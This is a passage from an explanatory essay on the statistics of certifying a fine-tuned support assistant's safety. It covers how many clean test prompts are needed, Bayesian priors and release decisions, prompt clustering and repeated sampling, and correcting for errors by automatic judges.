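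A longer clean record for the base model can even increase the number of clean prompts needed from the fine-tuned model. If the base model had passed 3,000 prompts instead of 300, a company that was 80 percent sure would need 519 clean prompts, up from 223. The longer record mainly supports the possibility that the base model was almost perfect, and in the worst case, fine-tuning made the model worse exactly when the base model was almost perfect.

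Littlewood and colleagues suggest that confidence in "no worse" could come, for example, from a change made to fix known faults or from an extra safety check added around an otherwise unchanged system. A company that puts a new output filter on its assistant could make the second argument. Training the model to write better refund messages is a different kind of change, and the published experiments give no reason to be that confident in its safety.

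### How much a prior can support

The 83 prompts were sufficient only if one was already 90 percent confident that the failure rate was at most 0.1 percent. Littlewood and Strigini give a rough way to estimate how much past success would justify that confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The company would therefore need eight earlier fine-tuned assistants that were similar enough to the new one and all met the 0.1 percent limit in use, a record few teams could produce. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists.

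The problem gets worse as the threshold falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also could not avoid the long wait by extrapolating from the improvement seen as engineers fix bugs.

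A prior can close the gap on paper, but only if it is already almost as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours, after watching it for a thousand. In one version of their calculation, the assessor must have put those odds at 49.9 percent before the test began. The company's 1 percent threshold is much less demanding. The company can meet it with 299 real prompts, and a prior would reduce that number by a couple of hundred at most.

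### How far one result can move the odds

One can also separate the evidence from the belief, and calculate how much a test result should change anyone's mind. Kaur does this by comparing two possible failure rates: an elevated one, p_u, and an acceptable one, p_s. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. If the elevated rate is 1 percent, the acceptable rate is 0.5 percent, and none of 300 prompts produces an unsafe answer, the ratio is 0.22. This clean result reduces the odds of the elevated rate relative to the acceptable one by a factor of about 4.5. No other result from 300 prompts would be stronger evidence of safety, and Kaur calls this maximum the "evidential ceiling" of the test.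 Scoring or grouping the same answers differently cannot raise it.

Solving for n gives the size of test needed to shift the odds by a chosen factor F:

n ≥ ln F / ln[(1 − p_s) / (1 − p_u)]

If the elevated rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 percent, it takes 138 clean prompts to multiply the odds in favor of the acceptable rate by 2, 458 to multiply them by 10, and 915 to multiply them by 100. Dividing both rates by ten multiplies these numbers by about ten.

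Kaur also asks when a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test. The table gives the factors for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, again with an acceptable rate of half the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | Clean test shifts odds by | One failure shifts odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7, toward acceptable | 6.8, toward acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7, toward acceptable | 1.8, toward acceptable |
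| 0.1% | 1.3, toward acceptable | 1.5, toward elevated |
| 0.01% | 1.03, toward acceptable | 1.95, toward elevated |

A clean test and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13 percent. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate and the clean test is stronger above it, but Kaur's summary of this result is easy to misread. Once the elevated rate passes about 0.27 percent, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the *lower* rate, because a model with the higher rate would probably have failed more often. The first two rows therefore compare stronger and weaker evidence of safety.

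This reasoning applies only to how often a model fails. If the failure is giving instructions for a weapon, one reproducible case proves that the model can produce them, and Kaur notes that no number of prompts without such a failure can prove that it can't.

### A release decision

The shift the company needs depends on its prior odds that the model is unsafe and on how bad each mistake would be. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected loss when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. A clean test must therefore shift the odds by a factor of at least L times the prior odds. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts when the rates are 1 and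 0.5 percent.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that fine-tuning has raised the failure rate to 1 percent, and that otherwise the rate is 0.1 percent. An unsafe release would cost $200,000 in refunds, repairs and lost customers, and a needless delay would cost $10,000. L is 20 and the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the required factor is 5. Before any test, the expected cost is $40,000 for releasing and $8,000 for waiting, so the company should wait.

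The company then runs its 300 prompts, and the model passes them all. This divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 15, so the probability falls from 20 percent to 1.6 percent. Releasing now has an expected cost of about $3,300 and waiting about $9,800, so the company should release the model. If the model had failed once, the probability would have fallen only to 14 percent, and waiting would still have been the better choice.

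The decision depends on three numbers that the company more or less made up, and changing any one of them reverses it. With those numbers, the decision looks comfortable, since 178 clean prompts would have been enough.

| Assumption changed | Clean prompts needed | Release after 300 clean prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | Yes |
| A safe model fails on 0.5% of messages, not 0.1% | 320 | No |
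| The chance that the model is unsafe is 50%, not 20% | 332 | No |
| An unsafe release costs $2 million, not $200,000 | 433 | No |

The company could release the new model in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for doing this with self-driving cars, which keeps the early risk small while safe operation provides evidence for the next stage. The company could start by sending the model 5 percent of its traffic, or 500 messages a day, and having people check the answers. A 1 percent failure rate would produce about five failures a day, and the staff would probably notice within the first day or two.

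### When the tester also wants to ship

The case for priors is that the company knows something before it tests, and ignoring that knowledge makes its decision worse. A team that has never seen a fine-tuned model go wrong and one that sees it every month should not need the same evidence. Stating a prior also exposes assumptions that would otherwise influence the release meeting unrecorded. Priors help most when samples are small.

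But the people who choose the prior usually want the model released. In the calculations above, they can turn a refusal into an approval with the same test data by choosing a discount of 0.3 instead of 0.1, or a risk of 20 percent instead of 50. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that strong priors need a scientific foundation, and observed that software engineering had a long history of strong claims for development methods with little evidence.

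Drug companies have the same incentive, and their regulator has decided to allow priors under certain conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers Bayesian methods as the main analysis of a trial, including borrowing information from earlier trials. The FDA expects these methods to be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where there are few patients to test. Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies are expected to justify their priors, define success explicitly, and work out in advance how the design would perform.

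The company could adopt the same rules with almost no extra work. Before testing, it would write down the prior, any discount and the two costs, along with the evidence for each. It would also report how often its plan passes a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent. Such a model passes the ordinary 299-prompt test 5 percent of the time and the 83-prompt plan 43 percent of the time. A customer who does not share the company's 90 percent confidence can see from the 43 percent how little protection the shorter test gives. A prior is therefore easier to defend in an internal decision, where the company bears the consequences of being too optimistic, than in a safety claim to customers. For that claim, the company should run the 299 prompts.

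## Which prompts to test, and what counts as one example

The upper bound on the failure rate holds only for the population from which the company drew its prompts, so it covers real messages to the assistant only if the prompts resembled them. A customer who reads that the model passed 299 prompts will probably assume that they did.

Suppose the company's largest language, which makes up 60 percent of traffic, is English. The company draws 300 English messages at random, the model passes them all, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99 percent. If fine-tuning has left the model failing on every message in the other four languages, the bound is still correct for English, but the assistant fails 4,000 times a day. A larger English test would not reveal the problem. Kaur makes the general point that if all the failures are on kinds of messages that the test almost never samples but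 customers almost always send, a model can pass every example in the test and still fail close to 100 percent of the time in use. To conclude anything about its customers, the company needs a "linking assumption", which states how the test population relates to the traffic.

### Stretching the bound to cover real traffic

One usable assumption limits how badly the test under-represents any kind of message. For each kind, divide its share of traffic by its share of the test population, and call the largest of these ratios w. No kind can then add more than w times as much to the failure rate in use as it adds to the failure rate in the test. Adding up over all kinds gives

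failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate on the test population

so the company can multiply its upper bound by w. Within each kind, the test prompts must still resemble the traffic.

Suppose the second language makes up 20 percent of traffic but only 4 percent of the test, or 12 prompts out of 300, and nothing else is as badly under-represented. Then w is 5, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.99 to 4.97 percent. To certify the model at 1 percent, the company would need a bound of 0.2 percent on the test population, which takes 1,497 clean prompts. The full factor of 5 is needed because a model that fails on a quarter of the messages in that language and on nothing else has a failure rate of 1 percent on the test population and 5 percent in use. In the English-only test, w is infinite because the test contains none of the other languages.

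The same factor, w, can cover changes in traffic after release. If the company expects that no kind of message will more than double its share of traffic, it can set w to 2 and require 598 test prompts with no failures.

A team that over-samples difficult messages can correct for this by giving less weight to messages that were more likely to be selected, as long as it knows each message's chance of selection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of choosing test cases for a small language model that sorts text by sentiment. On one data set the model was wrong 7.75 percent of the time. In samples of 200 cases, random sampling found about 17 errors, and a method that favoured cases the model was unsure about found about 85. Without weighting, those 85 errors would suggest an error rate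 of 43 percent. The weighted methods are better at finding failures, but random sampling was among the more accurate methods for estimating the error rate, and the exact bound does not apply to a weighted count.

### Logs, hand-written prompts and model-written prompts

A random sample of logged messages comes closest to w = 1. Software engineers call testing on such a sample operational testing. The company should draw its 300 messages from a month of logs rather than from one afternoon, when a single delivery problem might dominate the messages. If it has not yet released an assistant, it can use old emails to its support staff. But people may write differently to a machine, and w covers only the differences the company has thought of.

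Prompts that the company's engineers write have no selection probability, so nobody can calculate w for them. They are still the best way to check for a failure the team already fears but ordinary messages would rarely trigger. The company should count them separately. If it tests 200 logged messages and 100 invented attacks, and the model passes them all, the upper bound on the failure rate in traffic is about 1.5 percent, because only the 200 logged messages count towards it.

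A language model can write hundreds of prompts in minutes, but its instructions restrict what it writes. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for safety, security and privacy, includes prompts based on existing attack collections and reports of real AI incidents. Its instructions for one category limit prompts to direct requests of one to three sentences and under 500 characters, with no role-play or hypothetical framing. The stated reason for the length limit is that "Real users type concise requests, not essays." Many users may do so, but a support desk also gets long complaints with an email thread pasted underneath, and safe responses to short prompts are not evidence that the model handles these long ones safely.

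### How far attack benchmarks are from ordinary traffic

Other teams can repeat a test that uses a public benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks from open-ended red teaming, in which people or programs search for failures and change the test as they discover new attacks. A benchmark samples a declared population, which rarely matches the company's own. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that teams in a few jurisdictions write the standard benchmarks in English, and compares the resulting gap in coverage to the exclusion of women from medical trials.

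Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts first by shared words and word pairs, then by sentence embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the meanings are more similar. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real messages was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. On another measure, of the distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real messages (0.014 to 0.020). Running both benchmarks therefore does not bring a team much closer to covering ordinary use.

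Part of the gap may reflect how varied ordinary messages are, since two random customer questions would not resemble each other much either. The distances also can't be converted into a value of w. Kaur adds that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, while an assistant's real traffic also includes attempts at misuse and deliberate attacks. A benchmark could be far from ordinary messages and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

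If a model withstands AdvBench, the company can plausibly assume that it won't give instructions for a crime when handling refund requests, because customers rarely ask for them. The company can't assume the same about disclosing another customer's data, because an innocent question about an order can lead to that and AdvBench was not built to test for it.

### Why ten paraphrases are not ten examples

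Even a test set that covers the right kinds of message may contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose the company writes 30 templates, such as a request to return a product, and has a model produce ten variants of each. If the assistant handles one return request properly, it will probably handle the other nine too.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between templates rather than within them. At ρ = 0, two variants of one template are no more alike in their results than two unrelated prompts, and at ρ = 1 all ten variants pass or fail together. If each result has variance σ², the average of m results from one template has variance

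(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

because each result is correlated with the m − 1 others. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the company's 300 prompts give an average as precise as about 158 independent ones would.

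Measured correlations between questions from the same source vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found about 0.74 for variants of school mathematics problems and a median of 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. For 100 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Nominal 95 percent intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99 percent of the time with 100 templates and 51 percent of the time with ten. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the correlation was about 0.9. The benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and accounting for this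 increased the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

Translations of the same prompt also form a cluster. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the translations as related made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same question. If the company translated 60 prompts into its five languages and found the same correlation, the resulting 300 prompts would give about as much information as 141 independent ones.

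Safety suites often don't label which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to look for groups of similar prompts. They found some grouping in HarmBench and more in the prompt sets of Garak, a tool that probes models for security flaws. From tests on two small models, they concluded that the usual count overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They assumed that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success, so their correction may be too severe when small changes in wording affect the result.

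Messages from one customer may also resemble each other. A random sample of all logged messages avoids this problem, but testing 15 messages from each of 20 customers does not. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same design effect to texts by the same person. An adaptive attack is an extreme case. Kaur counts 100 probes by an expert as one trial if each probe is based on the last answer. A second independent trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

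### Calculating a bound for clustered prompts

Kaur advises against putting 158 into the exact formula in place of 300, which would give an upper bound of 1.88 percent. The Clopper-Pearson bound is based on independent yes-or-no trials, and it needs whole numbers of trials and failures. The effective sample size describes the variance of an average and is usually a fraction (157.9 here). If one of the 300 answers were a failure, the company would also have to decide whether to enter it as one failure in 158 or as 0.53 of a failure.

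The beta-binomial model handles the clustering directly. It gives each template its own failure rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution. The beta distribution here describes real differences between templates rather than the company's beliefs. For an overall failure rate p and a correlation ρ, its parameters are

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The probability that all m variants of one template pass is then

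b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

At a failure rate of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.1, the first variant has a 99 percent chance of passing. If it passes, the second has a 99.1 percent chance, and if the first nine pass, the tenth has a 99.5 percent chance, so each variant is a weaker test than the last. Multiplying the ten probabilities and raising the product to the power of 30 gives a 12 percent chance that an unacceptable model passes the whole test. The upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent.

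| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Model with p = 1% passes all 300 | Upper bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 12% | 1.42% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 27% | 2.3% |
| 0.74 | 39 | 57% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 74% | 9.5% |

For a clean test, the shortcut's 1.88 percent is more cautious than the model's 1.42 percent, so the company would ask for more prompts than it needs if it used the shortcut. But the model's beta distribution is an assumption. If 9 percent of templates caused all the failures, each on about 11 percent of its variants, the overall rate would still be 1 percent and the correlation still 0.1, but the chance of a clean test would be 14 percent rather than 12 percent.

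Adding templates helps much more than adding variants. At a correlation of 0.1, the company could certify the model with 430 clean prompts, using 43 templates with ten variants each. If it kept its 30 templates, it would need 18 variants of each, or 540 clean prompts. With one prompt per template, it would need 299 clean prompts.

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, because its results don't vary. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends are then zero, just like ordinary ones. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they also gave unreliable intervals for small tests. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from other results. Using a pilot on 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with ten templates as with 100, and the measured ratio was 3.52. When the intervals were widened using the pilot's correlation,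 they again contained the true score 93 to 98 percent of the time. But when the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the widened intervals for ten templates contained the true value only 76 percent of the time.

The company could estimate the correlation from an earlier assistant that failed more often, but rare failures may not cluster in the same way. Without a good estimate, it can count templates instead of prompts, as in the last row of the table. The resulting bound of 9.5 percent is valid whatever the correlation but too high to be of much use, so the company has good reason to test 300 unrelated messages from the start.

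### Five answers to one prompt

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same prompt can get an acceptable answer one time and an unacceptable one the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt, or ten or more before release. If the company followed this advice and collected five answers to each of its 300 prompts, it would have 1,500 answers but still only 300 prompts.

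Let x be the probability that the model fails on a particular prompt. The failure rate p is the average of x over the population. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate has two terms:

Var(x)/n + E[x(1 − x)]/(nK)

The variance of a model's average score comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the randomness of the answers. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second part. Miller works through a case in which the expected score on each prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds.

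Suppose the model fails half the time on 2 percent of the company's messages and never on the rest, for a failure rate of 1 percent. Sampling five answers to each of 300 prompts, instead of one, then reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate by about 40 percent, so the 1,500 answers give about as precise an estimate as single answers to 500 independent prompts. Even unlimited answers to the 300 prompts would match single answers to only about 600. If the model instead fails every time on 1 percent of messages and never on the rest, the extra answers add no precision.

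How much each of the two terms contributes differs from test to test. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. One had questions about simple tables, and the other had questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more from question to question on the table task.

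Since the company does not know how the model's failures are spread, 1,500 clean answers guarantee the same upper bound as 300, which is 0.99 percent. Treating the answers as independent would give 0.2 percent. The longer test is also harder to pass. If a model fails on every message with probability 0.1 percent, its chance of a clean test falls from 74 percent with 300 answers to 22 percent with 1,500. Repeated answers are therefore not worth collecting for certification, though they are useful for finding the prompts on which the model is unreliable.

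Other studies show how much counting every response as an independent example can overstate the sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt, which made the 2,400 responses worth about 407 independent ones. If ρ is this correlation, the effective sample size from repeating one item can never exceed 1/ρ (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025). At 0.258, one prompt can never be worth more than about four independent responses, however many times it is repeated. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, repeated each of its 225 items 30 times at a setting that made the answers nearly identical. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

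If every answer takes the same effort to collect and new prompts take none, the best plan is to collect one answer per prompt, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives from a similar two-term formula. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested a similar choice on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the same budget first for more questions and then for rewordings.

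Collecting several responses per prompt also creates two failure rates, one per prompt and one per response, which readers can easily confuse. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports 4 failures in 328 prompts, or 1.2 percent per prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Kaur notes that the number of harmful responses is missing, so nobody can calculate the rate per response. That is the rate that matters to users, because each user receives a single response. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. For the company, that would mean between 24 and 122 failures a day. The card also mentions that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were affected. The company can avoid the ambiguity by reporting how many prompts it tested, how many responses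 it collected for each, and how many of those responses failed.

The company should test the model at the temperature its customers will get. Setting the temperature to zero is meant to remove randomness by making the model pick the most likely next word each time. *The Instability of Safety* found that this makes refusals more stable, with a flip rate of 7.8 percent against 19.4 percent at a temperature of one. But Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. It can move the average failure rate in either direction, because a prompt on which the model fails a tenth of the time may never produce a failure at temperature zero, and a prompt on which it usually fails may produce one every time.

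## Errors made by an automatic judge

Every bound so far assumes that every label is correct. Most teams leave the labelling to an automatic judge, which will miss some failures and wrongly mark some acceptable answers as failures. When failures are as rare as the company needs them to be, these false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

### From failures to flags

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an answer that is a failure. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags an acceptable answer. If a share p of answers are failures, the judge correctly flags TPR × p of all answers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p). Together these make up the flagged rate:

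flagged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Suppose the company's judge catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable answers. If the model fails on 1 percent of messages, the judge flags 2.78 percent of its answers. At 10,000 answers a day, that is 278 flags, of which 80 are failures and 198 are false alarms. If the model never failed, the judge would still flag 200 answers a day.

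The company therefore can't treat flags as failures. Even a flawless model would get about six flags in 300 answers, and it would get none only 0.2 percent of the time. If the judge were instead lenient, raising no false alarms but catching only 20 percent of failures, a model with a 1 percent failure rate would get through 300 prompts without a flag 55 percent of the time, rather than the 4.9 percent the company intended. To interpret the flags, the company has to know the judge's error rates, which requires people to label some answers.

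### A certification test that allows for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the flagged-rate formula into a certification test. People label a small set of answers, and the judge labels the same ones, which gives estimates of its TPR and FPR. The judge then labels a much larger set alone. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, a failure rate below p0 means a flagged rate below

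f = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p0

To allow for chance, the team certifies the model only if the observed flagged rate is below f − 1.645 × √V, where

V = f(1 − f)/n_J + p0² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − p0)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀

Here n_J is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-labelled set. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more answers, which takes little effort. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and only more human labels can reduce them.

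The paper's main illustration uses a threshold of 25 percent, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose a team applies that plan to a model that fails on 20 percent of answers, with a judge as good as the company's. According to the paper's formulas, a test using only the 100 human labels would certify the model about 30 percent of the time. Adding the judge labels raises this to about 45 percent. If the team knew the judge's TPR and FPR exactly, it would certify the model almost every time. Feng and colleagues call the difference between these last two rates the "oracle gap".

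Further experiments, each repeated 1,000 times, applied the test to three real data sets. Two involved small models that classified comments as toxic or tweets as hate speech, and the third had answers from Alpaca-7B with reference safety labels. The test kept false certifications to about 5 percent. It had considerably more power than a test using human labels alone when the judge was good, but could have less when the judge was poor.

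In one of their examples, a hate-speech classifier was wrong 41 percent of the time, above the threshold of 30 percent. In a sample of 25 labelled tweets, the judge's estimated FPR was 53 percent. That put f at 67 percent, so the observed flagged rate of 45 percent looked low and the test wrongly certified the classifier. In another sample of 25, the same judge's estimated FPR was zero, and the test correctly refused to certify the classifier.

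### When only one answer in a hundred is a failure

At the company's threshold of 1 percent, the same method has to detect a very small difference. The judge flags 2.00 percent of answers from a flawless model and 2.78 percent from a model at the threshold, a difference of 0.78 percentage points. If people have labelled 200 acceptable answers, the standard error of the estimated false positive rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/200), or 0.99 points, which is larger than that difference.

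If the estimates were exactly right and the judge had labelled an unlimited number of answers, the company would certify only models with a flagged rate below about 1.2 percent. Even a flawless model would exceed that limit. With 200 labelled answers, a flawless model would pass only if the judge happened to raise at least seven false alarms among them instead of the expected four, which would happen about 11 percent of the time. To give a flawless model a 50 percent chance of passing, the company would need about 850 labelled acceptable answers, nearly three times the 299 labels needed without a judge.

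The company would know even less about the TPR. Two hundred random answers from a model at the threshold contain about two failures. If the judge catches both, its estimated TPR is 100 percent and the formula for V adds no uncertainty for it. But a judge that catches only 22 percent of failures would still catch both 5 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the TPR is at least 80 percent, the company would need at least 14 failures, all caught by the judge. Finding that many in random traffic would take about 1,400 human labels, which would already measure the failure rate directly.

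The guarantee against false certification also weakens when failures are rare. It limits the probability to 5 percent plus error terms that shrink with the square root of the number of labelled failures, so it provides little assurance when there are only two. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision for rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

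Attack prompts would produce failures faster, but a judge that detects bomb-making instructions may miss another customer's address in a refund email.

### When human labels alone do better

A team can also rearrange the flagged-rate formula to estimate the failure rate:

p = (flagged rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for language models, with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty about the judge. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw judge labels almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

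The correction removes the bias but can leave the estimate very imprecise. With the company's judge and 200 labelled acceptable answers, uncertainty about the FPR alone gives the estimated failure rate a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. Without a judge, having people label 200 random answers and counting the failures gives a standard error of 0.70 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. To meet this condition, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable answers must be at least 99.04 percent accurate when the failure rate is 1 percent, and about 99.9 percent accurate when it is 0.1 percent. Roughly, the judge must be wrong less often than the model it checks. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on human preferences from Chatbot Arena,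 although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on exam questions. Eight models checked one another's answers, making 56 pairs. Using the judge saved human labels in only six pairs on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The calculation leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's errors. By the same formula, using the company's judge would take about 3.4 times as many human labels as direct checking at a 1 percent failure rate.

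### Using the judge to adjust a human count

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human count and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which answers people happened to read. The estimate is

human failure share + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the human-labelled set)

Suppose people find three failures in 300 answers, or 1 percent. The judge flags 4 percent of those 300 but 2.78 percent of another 10,000, which suggests that the 300 were worse than average. With λ = 0.28, the estimate falls from 1 percent to 0.66 percent.

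The original method sets the weight λ to 1. For the company's judge, this would more than double the variance of the human count, because most of the flags are false alarms. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the variance, about 0.28 here. At a failure rate of 1 percent, this weight reduces the variance by about 22 percent, so 300 human labels give the same precision as about 380 would without the judge. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPI methods usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges.

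However, PPI++ has a dangerous flaw when people find no failures. The estimated best weight is then zero, and so are the estimated failure rate and its standard error. In the version that Feng and colleagues describe, the test certifies the model in this case, however few answers people have read. With 100 human labels, a model that fails on 1 percent of messages would pass this way 37 percent of the time.

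PPI also requires the human-labelled answers to resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the labelled set and the test set have different failure rates, for instance because the team added known failures to the labelled set. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

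If there are too few human labels to estimate the judge's error rates precisely, the team can restrict those rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, TPR and FPR together, but restricts the TPR and FPR to ranges calculated from the human-labelled answers. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30 percent. These gains in accuracy are useful, but neither approach provides a guarantee against false certification.

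If the fixed limits on the error rates are wrong, having the judge label more answers does not remove the bias. When failures are rare, errors in the FPR matter most. If the company assumes an FPR of 2 percent when it is really 1.5 percent, the simple Rogan-Gladen correction estimates that a model with a 1 percent failure rate fails on only 0.37 percent of messages. A half-point error in the TPR would lower the estimate only to 0.99 percent.

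### Having people read the flagged answers

Human review can remove the false alarms directly. The company has the judge label 10,000 answers, and people read everything it flags, which is about 200 answers for a very safe model. The company still doesn't know how many failures the judge missed among the other 9,800.

If the company assumes nothing about the judge's TPR, it can't infer anything from the lack of a flag, so people must also read a random sample of the unflagged answers. Suppose they find no failures among the flagged answers. Unflagged answers make up 98 percent of the total, so the company needs an upper bound of 1/0.98 percent, or about 1.02 percent, on their failure rate. To get it, people must read 293 unflagged answers without finding a failure, only six fewer than the ordinary test requires, in addition to the 200 flagged answers they have already read.

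If the company assumes that the judge catches at least some minimum share of failures, it can expect a model with a 1 percent failure rate to produce flagged failures at a rate of at least 1 percent times that share. The table shows how many answers the judge must label if people read only the flagged ones and find no failures.

| Lowest TPR assumed | Answers the judge labels | Answers people read |
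|---|---|---|
| 80% | 373 | about 7 |
| 50% | 598 | about 12 |
| 20% | 1,497 | about 30 |
| 10% | 2,995 | about 60 |
| No assumption | 10,000 | about 200 flagged and 293 unflagged |

Even an assumed true positive rate (TPR) of 10 percent reduces the number of answers people must read from 299 to about 60. But the TPR is an average over all kinds of failure. If fine-tuning has introduced a new kind that the judge never detects, such as a privacy breach in one language, the TPR for those failures is zero, and the judge's results on older failures would not show this.

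### When fine-tuning changes the judge's errors

A before-and-after comparison largely cancels the judge's false alarms if the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models. The difference between the models' flagged rates is then (TPR − FPR) times the difference between their failure rates, so the company's judge would show a real rise of 1 point as 0.78 points. But fine-tuning is meant to change how a model answers, and the new style may change the judge's TPR and FPR.

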